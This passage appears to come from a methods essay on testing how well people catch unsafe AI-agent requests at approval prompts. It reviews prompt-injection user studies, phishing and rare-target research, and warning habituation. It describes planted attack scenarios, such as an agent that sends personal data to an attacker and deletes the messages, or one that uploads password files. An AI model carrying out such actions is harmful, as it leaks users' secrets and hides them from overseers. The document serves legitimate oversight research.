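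The rates also seem to be shares of completed scenarios, although the paper describes them as shares of people. Of 183 people, 15 would be 8.2% and 16 would be 8.7%, so no whole number gives 8.6%. But each person did three scenarios, and 47 of the resulting 549 is 8.6%. The other rates fit 36 and 45 out of 180 scenarios. So participants probably noticed something in 8.6% of the scenarios that came with a disclaimer. The share of people who noticed at least one attack was much higher, at 28% (85 of 303) across the three groups.

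The uneven group sizes affect how far we can trust the comparison between warnings. If each participant had an equal chance of being assigned to any of the three groups, one group would almost never end up with 183 of the 303 people. The researchers may have run an early round with the disclaimer alone and added the other warnings later. That would be harmless if the later participants were similar to the earlier ones. If they weren't, some of the difference between 8.6% and the other two rates may come from who took part. The gap between the reminder and the alert is nine scenarios out of 180, which could easily be due to chance.

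HAT-Lab measured whether people reported noticing something unusual, which is different from whether they refused the agent's work. Someone may notice an odd detail and use the work anyway, or reject it for an unrelated reason without noticing the attack. The figure is also generous because it counts "unsure" as noticing. Participants could describe what the attack had done in only 2.7% of cases with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. Because every scenario contained an attack, we can't tell how often people would have reported something unusual when nothing was wrong. People who had just dismissed an alert about suspicious output had an obvious reason to answer "yes".

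Some of the attacks also left little evidence. In the email scenario, the agent sent personal information to the attacker and then deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. The interrupting alert increased the rate of noticing from only 9.3% to 15% in that scenario, compared with 9.8% to 50% in a web search scenario where participants could check the agent's sources. Participants may therefore have missed attacks because the evidence was hard to find, as well as because they were not looking.

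Even this study primed participants somewhat by asking them, before the tasks, whether they had come across problems with AI systems, how often they double-checked the output and how confident they were of spotting errors. More seriously, the published questionnaire for the cover-letter scenario includes the neutral question about anything unusual and then, two questions later, reveals that hidden content had manipulated one of the letters. If participants filled in such a questionnaire after each scenario, they began their second and third scenarios knowing that the agent might be compromised.

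The same item undermines one of the study's conclusions. Participants rated the attack in a medical scenario as the most severe of the nine but noticed it only 7.3% of the time, and Li and colleagues conclude that people recognize risky tasks without acting more safely. But in the published questionnaire, the request for a severity rating is in the same sentence that discloses the attack. The rating therefore shows how bad people think the attack is once they know about it, and is little evidence of what they were aware of while they worked.

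Comparing the 63% of known-unnecessary data that Wu and colleagues' participants refused with HAT-Lab's 8.6% doesn't measure the effect of priming, because the two studies used different tasks, threats and outcomes. Measuring that effect would require a single study in which researchers tell a randomly chosen half of the participants what to look for.

### When realistic work does not lower performance

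A cover task does not necessarily make people worse at avoiding harm. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied manipulative web interfaces, such as a pre-ticked box or a question worded to confuse. Each of the 22 participants did eight everyday web tasks alone, such as buying a product, and supervised an agent called Operator on eight others. Each of the 16 websites contained one trap, and the researchers did not tell participants that the study was about traps.

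Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the trap under supervision in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the trap in both conditions, and in the remaining two, supervisors did worse. Some gains were large, with avoidance rising from 33% to 80% for the pre-ticked box and from 45% to 82% for the confusing question. About eleven people did each task in each condition, so one person changes these figures by roughly nine percentage points.

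The supervisors' attention still narrowed. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and missed the traps on other products. One participant said they had not even seen the other options.

People avoided more traps while noticing fewer because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping the agent protects against a trap even when the person hasn't noticed it. But every task contained a trap, so stopping was never a mistake, and the study cannot show how much legitimate work such caution would interrupt.

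Operator also contributed to this result. Tang and colleagues chose it because it had done best in an earlier test without supervision, where it either avoided the trap or paused to ask the user in all 16 tasks. Participants working alone did not have its help. When supervising, participants also watched a recording that they could pause or skip, and skipping a video is easier than abandoning a purchase one wants to make.

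Like HAT-Lab, the study became less neutral as it went on, because participants filled in a questionnaire about manipulative design after each task. Only their first task was free of that hint. The researchers varied the order of tasks and conditions, which spreads the effect across both ways of working but does not remove it. The study is still useful evidence that a realistic job does not always lower performance. Whether performance rises or falls depends on what the agent does by itself and how easy it is to stop.

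### Building the flow of work

The researcher should start by giving participants a goal with its own success criterion, preferably one that software can check, such as whether the login page passes its tests. Participants must be able to meet the criterion while refusing every unsafe request. Otherwise the study forces them to choose between finishing the task and being careful, as Chen and colleagues' upload requirement may have done. The agent therefore needs to respond sensibly to each refusal, for example by trying another method or skipping that step.

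It is best to collect the legitimate requests before writing any unsafe ones. Running the agent on the task several times will show which permissions it normally needs, and these requests form the bulk of the session. The researcher can then write unsafe requests that resemble them in tool, length and wording. For the login page, the pairs might look like this:

| Legitimate request | Unsafe request | How a participant could tell |
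|---|---|---|
| Install the login library named in the task notes | Install a library with one letter different | The name does not match the notes |
| Delete the `build` folder | Delete the `uploads` folder | The notes say that `uploads` holds customers' only copies |
| Send the test log to the team's server | Send `.env` to an outside address | The file holds passwords and the address is unfamiliar |
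| Change how long a login lasts | Switch off the password check | The change defeats the purpose of the page |

Without such pairs, people can learn a shortcut. In Yan's study, the spending, sending and deleting categories each included needed actions and overreach, but both actions in the private-information category were overreach. A participant could have blocked both by refusing anything to do with private information, without considering what the day's errands required.

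The last column of the table matters as much as the pairing, because if participants have no means of recognizing a request as unsafe, their approval of it is not evidence about the interface. To check this, two or three colleagues who have not seen the answer key can sort the requests into safe and unsafe using only what participants will see. Any request they cannot agree on, even with unlimited time, needs rewriting. Some stretches of work should contain no unsafe requests, so that researchers can measure how often people raise false alarms.

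A scripted agent gives every participant the same requests, while a live one behaves more naturally but may not make the planted request when the study needs it. Li and colleagues ran each of their nine attacks ten times before the study, and 98.9% of those runs worked with the model they chose. A researcher who uses a live agent should run a similar test, check the log of every session and exclude from the count any unsafe request that never appeared.

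A pilot shows whether participants guess the study's real purpose. After the session, and before revealing that purpose, the researcher asks a few people what they thought the study was about. The researcher can then ask when they began to think so, what gave them the idea, and whether it changed how they answered the prompts. If several of them mention security, the researcher should review the materials.

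People who caught a planted attack will naturally guess that the study was about attacks, so their guesses don't show whether the consent form revealed the purpose. The simplest remedy is to give some of the pilot participants a version with no unsafe requests. Anyone in that group who suspects a security study got the idea from the materials or the setting. Researchers also should not drop everyone who guessed the purpose from the main results, since that would remove many of the people who caught an attack and lower the catch rate.

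Excluding careless participants can make people look better at catching unsafe actions than they are. Li and colleagues removed nine people who finished the 40-minute study in under 20 minutes. Some of them may have been skipping the work, but people who hurry through a real job also hurry through its approval prompts. A better rule judges effort on the cover task, for example by excluding only people who made no serious attempt at the login page. Researchers should set the rule before seeing who approved what.

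Cover tasks involve some deception, which an ethics board will want to review. The session ends with a debriefing, in which the researcher explains the real purpose, points out each planted request and says why the requests were concealed. Li and colleagues did this with all their participants. The debriefing should come after every other question, including those about confidence and suspicion, because it would prime participants' answers. The researcher should also tell participants that missing a planted request is common, and ask them not to describe the study to others who might take part.

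## How many unsafe requests to include, and where to put them

Each unsafe request adds data without adding a participant, but including too many can make even a good cover task fail, because people respond differently when unsafe requests are common. A developer who sees an agent propose three suspicious commands in ten minutes will start reading every prompt closely, whatever the consent form said.

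### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a little like airport X-ray images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "no tool" give up each search a little sooner, until they stop too early to find a tool.

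Miss rates alone cannot show whether people became worse at recognizing tools or less willing to report them. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* describes a similar experiment and also gives the false alarms, where people reported a tool that was not there. Ten people could press a key to reverse the answer they had just given, while ten others could not change their answers.

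| Displays with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Without corrections, *d′* is about 3.7 in both the top and bottom rows, while *c* rises from 0.59 to 1.37. People could tell tools from other objects as well as before, but they needed more evidence before reporting a tool. These estimates are rough because the false alarm rate in each row is based on only six or seven false alarms.

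The people who could correct themselves missed far fewer tools, and prevalence no longer had a statistically reliable effect on their misses. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that in many misses, people see the tool but have already pressed the "no" key out of habit. But the group had only ten people, and their misses still rose from 4% to 10%, so the result is weak evidence that prevalence had no effect. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* adds that the benefit of corrections depends on how hard the task is.

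Slips matter for approval prompts because a person can't undo an upload. A study should record whether participants try to stop the agent just after approving an action. If many do, a short delay before the command runs might help more than a clearer description of it.

Later research mostly supports the shifted criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion averaged 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, and sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

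The effect also depends on whether people get feedback on their accuracy. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave feedback after every search. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared searches in which 80% or 20% of displays contained a target. When targets were rare, the 106 people who got feedback missed a larger share of them, while the 98 who got none showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms. One explanation is that people without feedback suspect they are overlooking something. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found more misses when targets were rare, but they told people before each set how common targets would be.

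In an agent session, people see the effect of a wrongful refusal, because the agent stops or asks again, but approving an upload to an attacker looks like any other approval. They therefore get plenty of evidence of mistaken refusals and almost none of mistaken approvals. This imbalance seems likely to push them towards approval, although the search experiments did not test this kind of feedback.

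Evidence from radiologists is mixed on whether people miss more when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff cite a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease. They note that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, which leaves less room for slips than a search lasting under three seconds. But *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a later study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic and only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Approval prompts are probably closer to the quick searches, since people in Yan's simulated day who had to allow or deny every action spent about eight seconds on each.

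### Rare attacks in email and agent prompts

Judging an email is more like judging a prompt than finding a hammer is, because the person has to work out what the message means. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks (3, 15 or 60 emails). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

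Sawyer and Hancock describe the higher success rate for attacks as a reduced ability to detect and respond to them. The success rate alone doesn't establish that, because attacks would also succeed more often if people had shifted their criterion and become less willing to report any email. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the rate at which people reported harmless emails. Even then, three attacks per person would give only a very rough estimate of how well each person can tell attacks from harmless emails.

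Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that sensitivity can fall when phishing is rare, which differs from the usual result in visual search. One possible reason is that people can spot a suspicious email only by checking the sender or the link, and they stop checking when they expect no phishing. However, performance was close to chance in all three experiments, so sensitivity had little room to fall. Lapses of attention could have a similar effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

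For agent prompts, three studies with ordinary per-action approval used very different numbers of unsafe requests:

| Study | Unsafe requests | Catch rate | Participants | Their job | What made the requests unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 (50%) | 45% | Unpaid volunteers | Reviewing an agent's proposals | They broke an instruction, often because of earlier steps |
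| Yan | 7 of 18 (39%) | 59.6% | People from outside the software industry | Supervising a simulated day | The day's goals did not require them |
| Anthropic | 1 per coding session | 13.6% | Paid professional testers | Coding with an agent | The command was clearly dangerous |

These catch rates are not evidence that people catch a smaller share of unsafe requests when such requests are rarer. The study with the most unsafe requests has only the middle catch rate. The people, tasks and dangers also differ in every row, and Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt did not show the instruction that the requests violated.

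The low figure in the last row is still striking, because a clearly dangerous command should be the easiest of these to recognize. Something about the coding sessions made people worse at catching it. The rarity of unsafe requests is a plausible cause, but the testers were also busy with other work, had already answered many similar prompts, and had none of their own files at risk.

Two groups in Yan's study were tested with the same 18 agent actions, seven of which were overreach. For one group, automated review passed eight of the needed actions without asking and sent the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven that were overreach. That made 70% of this group's prompts unsafe, compared with 39% for the group that had to decide on all 18 actions. The group with automated review still approved 46% of the overreach, against 40% in the other group, though it should have approved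 less if only prevalence mattered. The difference is small, and people may relax when they believe that software has already checked the agent's actions, but the result shows that removing harmless prompts won't necessarily make people more suspicious of the rest.

Each of these studies fixed its number of unsafe requests in advance, so none can isolate the effect of prevalence. An experiment could do so by giving every participant a forty-prompt coding session that ends with the same dangerous command. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would see four other unsafe requests earlier in the session, and the rest would see none. The difference in how often the two groups refused the final command would measure the effect of the earlier requests.

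### Calculating results for a different prevalence

If one prompt in a thousand is unsafe in real use, a test session that matched that rate would take days. Researchers can instead include unsafe prompts at a higher rate and adjust the results mathematically to the real one. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) did this for a Microsoft product that helps security analysts sort the suspicious emails that employees report.

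Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. All of them classified 25 real emails, of which five (20%) were malicious, compared with 11 of 93 (about 12%) in the full collection. The control group saw its emails in random order without help. Another group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and the five emails the agent had supposedly flagged came first. The third group got the same order but did not know that an agent had arranged it. The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono gave each analyst two emails with false verdicts, one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious.

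The main outcome was the number of malicious emails that analysts correctly identified per minute. For the control group, the formula is

*R* = *pH* / [*pt*<sub>m</sub> + (1 − *p*)*t*<sub>b</sub>]

Here *p* is the share of emails that are malicious, *H* is the share of those that analysts catch, and *t*<sub>m</sub> and *t*<sub>b</sub> are the average minutes they spend on a malicious and a harmless email. The trial measured *H* and both times with *p* at 20%. Bono could then put any other value of *p* into the formula. For analysts with the agent, the calculation counts only the flagged emails, because the real product closes the others by itself.

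This gives the following advantage over the control group:

| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent makes no errors | Agent has 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| About 12% | 6.5 times as many per minute | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |

Precision is the share of flagged emails that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious emails that the agent flags. The agent helps most when malicious emails are rare, because unaided analysts then spend most of their time on harmless ones.

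The calculation changes *p* but holds *H* fixed, so it assumes that analysts would catch the same share of malicious emails at any prevalence. Bono recognizes this and argues that a prevalence of 20% should not dramatically change the control group's expectations. That is plausible for a move from 12% to 20%, especially among professionals who already have a sense of how much reported mail is malicious, but the trial did not test it. The assumption would be much harder to defend for a move from 20% to 1%.

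Fleck and Mitroff's experiment shows how large the error can be. People missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one. At that rate, they would have missed two of the 20 tools in a set of a thousand displays, but they missed about six. Similarly, mammographers missed 12% of cancers in the cancer-rich set but 30% in the clinic.

Telling participants that attacks are rare may not solve the problem either. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, expectations about prevalence affect a search differently depending on whether they come from experience or instructions.

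If only the criterion shifts, a high-prevalence test can still provide useful information about an interface, because *d′* would be the same at low prevalence. Suppose making unsafe requests rare raised the criterion in the ledger study by 0.78, as rarity did in Fleck and Mitroff's tool search. The catch rate would fall from 45% to about 18% with the conventional prompt, and from 76% to about 47% with the ledger. The test would have greatly overstated the protection from both interfaces, but the ledger's lead would shrink only from 31 points to about 29. The real shift for approval prompts could be quite different. If rarity also makes people check less, as the phishing results suggest it might, *d′* would fall too, possibly by more for an interface whose value depends on people reading it.

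Researchers can safely reweight a result to a different prevalence of unsafe requests if prevalence changes that result only through arithmetic, and if they measured the catch rate and wrongful refusal rate under realistic conditions. For example, if people refuse 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of legitimate ones, 89% of their refusals are correct when half of the requests are unsafe, but only 17% are correct when one in forty is unsafe.

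A researcher who wants to know how much protection people get at work should plant one or two unsafe requests among at least forty legitimate ones and recruit more participants to make up for the lost data. Ten in forty is acceptable for testing whether people can understand a new screen. Lengthening the session is a better way to lower the prevalence of unsafe requests than showing prompts more often, because Sawyer found in *Cyber Vigilance* that performance in a cyber-defense task also fell as events came faster.

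### When the first unsafe request should appear

A session with one unsafe request among forty has a prevalence of 2.5% wherever the researcher puts that request. But participants are still learning how the agent works at prompt three, and by prompt forty approving its requests has become routine. In Anthropic's study, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after fifty or more prompts.

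An early request therefore measures how a new user reacts. People make most real decisions after getting used to the agent, and a late request measures how they react then. A study with only early requests will probably overstate protection, even if the session goes on for another hour.

Giving everyone the unsafe request at the same point means they have had similar experiences before it, which makes a comparison between interfaces more precise. But the result then applies only to that point, which may be unusual. For instance, if the request arrives just as the login page passes its tests, participants may be celebrating or may have stopped reading. Random placement avoids tying the result to one moment, but it can put a request where it makes no sense, such as a request to upload a test log before any tests have run. A compromise is to choose three or four suitable points in the task and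 randomly assign participants to them, in equal numbers for each interface.

The researcher should place unsafe requests at stages of the work, such as "after the first test run", rather than at prompt numbers. People with standing rules or automated review may see fifteen prompts where others see forty, so they would never see a request planted at prompt forty. The researcher should still record how many prompts each person had answered before the unsafe request appeared.

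Regular spacing and a complete shuffle both work poorly when there are several unsafe requests. People may notice that every tenth request is strange, while a shuffle can put three attacks in a row. Yan used two fixed orders, varied within each part of the day so that overreach was not concentrated at the end.

The order of the emails in the phishing trial complicates one of its results. Analysts with the agent missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly labeled harmless, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono takes this as a sign that analysts tend to agree with the agent when it calls an email harmless. That probably explains much of the difference, but the order may also have contributed. Analysts with the agent saw four malicious emails among the first five, and the mislabeled one was the only malicious email in the remaining twenty. Control analysts saw theirs in random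 order. Another group saw the same order as the analysts with the agent, but without the verdicts. Including that group in the comparison could separate the two influences, but the reported comparison for these emails leaves it out.

### How obvious the danger should be

The choice of unsafe requests can change a catch rate as much as the choice of interface. In Yan's per-action group, between 32% and 35% of participants approved each of five overreach actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, while 21% approved the public post and 88% approved the call to the airport. Leaving out the airport call would raise the group's overall catch rate from about 60% to 68%. The catch rate would have been near 79% if participants had approved all seven actions as rarely as the public post, and near 12% if they had approved them all as often as the call.

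An obviously dangerous command, such as one that deletes every file in the project, is a useful minimum test. If people approve it, they are probably not reading the prompts. But people who catch it may still miss a library name with one wrong letter. An unsafe request that looks plausible tests for this, but whether participants were wrong to approve it is more open to dispute. Researchers who use both kinds should report the results separately, because a combined average depends on how many of each they included.

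Researchers are not always good at predicting which requests people will find difficult. The Phish Scale rates how hard a phishing email is to detect, but Braun (2025), in *Different Seas Different Phishes*, found that this rating did not significantly predict dangerous interactions with the emails among employees in several industries. The scenario mattered more, and limited offers that people might not want to miss led to considerably more dangerous interactions. A pilot in which people judge the planted requests is a better guide to their difficulty than the researcher's own judgment.

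The mix of dangers matters too, because people seem to adjust to how often they meet each kind. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes an experiment that kept the total number of targets the same but made one type rarer than the other. People missed more of the rare type, but their false alarms did not change. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a more extreme example, a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In a session with five suspicious uploads and one harmful deletion, people may therefore learn to watch for uploads, which would make the deletion look harder to catch than it would be by itself.

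### What one caught attack does to the next

Someone who has just refused to upload a password file knows that the agent can propose dangerous actions. They may also guess that the researcher planted the request. Either way, they will expect more unsafe requests and will probably refuse later ones on weaker evidence.

Visual search offers some evidence for this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, occasional known targets with feedback made people miss fewer of the rare ones, but the benefit for a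 given target depended on how often the probes matched it. So catching an unsafe upload may alert a developer to other uploads more than to deletions. The closest evidence from agent users is the small coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where people fixed silent defects more often right after a blatant one.

Alerting inflates an average over several requests. Suppose interface A leads people to catch 40% of unsafe requests and interface B 20%, as long as they have not caught one before. After their first catch, people using either interface catch 80%. With these invented figures, the catch rates would be:

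| Unsafe request | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Second | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| Third | 66% | 42% | 24 points |
| Average | 54% | 31% | 23 points |

In ordinary work a person may go months between attacks, so the first row is the best guide to how the interfaces would perform there. The average overstates both catch rates. It also slightly exaggerates A's lead, because A's users become alert sooner and A's average then includes catches that any alert person would have made.

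The main comparison between interfaces should use only the first unsafe request, because it is the only one that every participant sees before having had a chance to catch another. Researchers should commit to this before collecting any data. Comparing responses to the second request only among people who missed the first would not solve the problem. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but people who miss the first request with a good interface may be less careful, on average, than those who miss it with a bad one. The kind of request that comes first must also vary at random between participants, or the result will describe only one kind of danger.

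Some people who approve the first unsafe request also become more alert. Fleck and Mitroff's participants spent 161 milliseconds longer on the search after missing a rare target than on the search before the miss, though nobody had told them they had missed it. The effect could be much stronger if the agent reports "uploads folder deleted". The researcher should decide in advance what participants will see after each approval and keep it the same for every interface. Comparing wrongful refusals before and after the first unsafe request would then help show whether people became better at spotting danger or just more suspicious of everything.

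If each person sees only one unsafe request, no earlier one can have put them on alert, but the study won't show whether the misses come from a few careless people or from everybody. Giving each person several unsafe requests can show this. Performance on the second and third is also a fair measure of how well people would withstand a persistent attack, because a compromised agent may try again after a refusal, perhaps by sending the same file to a different address.

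## Making the session long enough for attention to fade

An unsafe request late in a session shows how people behave once they have settled in only if the session is long enough for them to do so. Several studies of agent approval have been too short for that. Yan told participants to expect about 15 minutes for 18 agent actions, and Hossain and colleagues collected 12 decisions per person. Some users of coding agents could face hundreds of prompts in a session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. If attention takes fifty prompts to fade, a study with 18 cannot detect the decline.

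A longer session may show that the catch rate falls without showing why. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Changing how the prompt looks might help someone who has stopped noticing it, but not someone who is tired.

### Four reasons a catch rate can fall

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. By the fortieth prompt, the developer in the login example has seen the same box and buttons so often that they click "yes" before reading it. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains this with the theory that the brain builds a model of whatever it sees and unconsciously compares what it sees later with that model. The response weakens when the two match, so it should return when the warning changes, and partly return after a rest, as the model fades.

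Vigilance decline is a loss of attention during a long, monotonous watch for something rare. It depends mainly on how long the person has been watching, regardless of what the prompts look like. Mind wandering, which Dewis and colleagues blamed for missed targets, could be one form of it.

Decision fatigue occurs when making many choices wears people down until they fall back on the easiest answer, which for an approval prompt is usually "yes". Hard decisions should tire people faster than easy ones.

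The remaining possibility is that the person's trust is justified. Thirty-nine harmless requests are evidence that the agent behaves well, so checking the fortieth less closely may be sensible. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI.

But a run of harmless requests should barely change how people judge a clearly dangerous command. Suppose a developer expects one request in 100 to be unsafe, and is as confident in that estimate as if it came from 100 earlier requests. After 50 harmless requests, the estimate falls to one in 150. If the next command is 1,000 times more likely to come from an unsafe request than from a legitimate one, Bayes' rule gives an 87% chance that it is unsafe, compared with 91% at the start of the session. Justified trust can therefore explain why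 people stop reading closely or approve a borderline request, but not why they would approve a clearly dangerous command after reading it.

Approvals alone don't reveal which process is at work. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, and the paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving instead of growing trust. These observations would help to tell the four apart:

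| Process | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Habituation | Catches recover when the prompt looks different, with no rest and no new information |
| Vigilance decline | Catches fall with minutes worked, even if there have been few prompts |
| Decision fatigue | Catches fall faster after hard decisions than after the same number of easy ones |
| Justified trust | People's own estimates of the danger fall, and catches recover when an unfamiliar agent takes over |

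A researcher can build some of these comparisons into one study. Everyone answers thirty-nine ordinary prompts, and the fortieth is dangerous. The researcher randomly assigns participants to four equal groups. One group sees the fortieth prompt in a new layout, one takes a ten-minute break just before it, one learns that a different agent has taken over, and one carries on as before. None of these changes perfectly isolates one cause. A new layout may look like a hint that something is wrong, and a break relieves habituation, vigilance decline and fatigue. But if the break improves detection and the new layout does not, habituation is probably not the main reason people miss the dangerous prompt. Spreading the same forty prompts over ninety minutes for some people and thirty for others would separate the effect of time from the effect of repetition.

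Decision times are an imperfect measure of fading attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that drop while approval rates stay constant, or that don't rise when the agent's operations become more complex. The first sign is ambiguous because people also get faster with practice. The second is better evidence because even a practiced reader needs more time to read a longer command.

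The rate of wrongful refusals can help distinguish people who have stopped reading from people who still read but need more evidence before they refuse. Suppose that, with a given prompt, people at first catch 50% of unsafe requests and wrongly refuse 10% of legitimate ones, and the catch rate then falls to 25%. If people now approve half of the prompts unread, both rates halve, so wrongful refusals fall to 5%. If they still read everything but have raised their criterion for refusing, with the same *d′*, wrongful refusals fall to about 2.5%. A single participant sees too few prompts to show this difference, but a few hundred participants together answer thousands.

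### What repeated warnings do to attention

Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them the same computer security warnings several times. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply by the second showing (described in Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, 2017). The experiment lasted one session, so it could not show whether attention came back the next day.

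Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each person saw 260 images a day, for three seconds each. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day in the same form. Another twenty, which the researchers called polymorphic, also appeared four times a day, but each time with a different change, such as a red background, an added symbol, or a jiggling or zooming animation. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and twenty of them were new each day.

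By comparing responses to repeated and new images, the researchers could distinguish habituation from fatigue, one of the rival explanations. A tired participant should respond less to every image, including ones they have never seen.

Attention declined within each day and over the week. The average number of fixations, the points where a person's gaze pauses, fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Each repeat of a warning within a day reduced fixations by about 0.25, or about 0.76 over the day's three repeats. About 0.37 returned overnight, roughly half of the day's loss. The brain scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no reliable recovery on the fifth.

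Varying the warning's appearance slowed the loss of attention but didn't stop it. Each repeat reduced fixations by about 0.31 for a warning that stayed the same and 0.20 for one that changed. Overnight recovery was no better for the changing warnings.

People can look at a warning without obeying it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. They set up an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday on their own Android phones. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Four were risky: charging the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling browsing data. The researchers told participants to refuse any app that requested one of these, tested them on the list and warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.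 About half the participants saw a warning that always looked the same, and the others saw one whose appearance changed.

The analysis covered 102 people and 7,248 warnings, of which 37% were risky. The refusal rate for risky apps started at 87% in both groups. After three weeks it had fallen to 55% with the unchanging warning and 76% with the changing one.

Much of the decline seems to come from the warning's unchanging appearance, because the group that saw the same warning each time lost 32 points, while the group whose warning changed lost 11. Growing trust is unlikely to explain that difference, since people in both groups who installed a risky app presumably saw nothing bad happen. Trust could explain the 11-point drop, as could boredom with the task or habituation to the changes themselves. Long monitoring and decision fatigue are unlikely causes of the decline, because participants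 saw fewer than five warnings on an average weekday.

The odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a day or more without warnings. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.98 to 4.9 calculated from the published standard error.

The field results are less directly relevant to unsafe agent requests than their long timescale suggests. Participants knew exactly which permissions to refuse, and more than a third of warnings contained one. A developer has no such list and may not see an attack for months, so the 87% at the start can't be used to estimate catch rates for agents. The later decline is more useful because it happened even though participants knew the right answer and had a reason to give it.

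Vance and colleagues conclude from the five-day scans that single-session studies are valid stand-ins for longer ones. That is reasonable for the direction of the effect, since attention fell both within a day and across days. But a single session may not show the right size of the effect, because attention can recover overnight and can fall further in a second week.

### Warnings that force people to interact

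Making people do something with the warning might help more than changing its appearance. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 872 online workers, who had to answer the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. At first only the "yes" button worked, and a line of text counted the dialogs each person had dismissed. After about two and a half minutes, that line changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early.

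Only 14% of people with the plain dialog pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared. Yellow text on a black background did about the same, at 15%. Designs that made people pause or act before they could press "yes" did much better. The share pressing "no" was 58% for people who had to sweep the mouse across the text and 73% for people who had to retype it.

These results were measured after heavy repetition, with no comparison group that had seen the dialog only once or twice. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues added such groups in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014) and found that repetition cut responses to the plain dialog to about a third, but did not reduce responses to the two designs that made people interact with the text.

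In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues later repeated the plain and mouse-sweep conditions with the original software. The table gives the share of people who pressed "no" at the first opportunity. Most groups had about a hundred people.

| Study and design | After 1 dialog | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, plain | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| 2014, mouse sweep | 58% | 58% | 55% |
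| 2019, plain | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| 2019, mouse sweep | 55% | 44% | 37% |

In the replication, the mouse sweep still worked much better than the plain dialog, but its effect faded. The drop from 55% to 37% is hard to attribute to chance, so calling the mouse sweep resistant to habituation now looks too strong.

The table also shows that a single-exposure test can understate or overstate one design's advantage over another. In 2014, the mouse sweep led by 10 points after one dialog and by 34 after twenty, so a short test would have badly underrated it. In 2019, its lead shrank slightly, from 27 points to 22. The absolute rates are easier to predict, since they fell in both studies except for the mouse sweep in 2014, which held steady.

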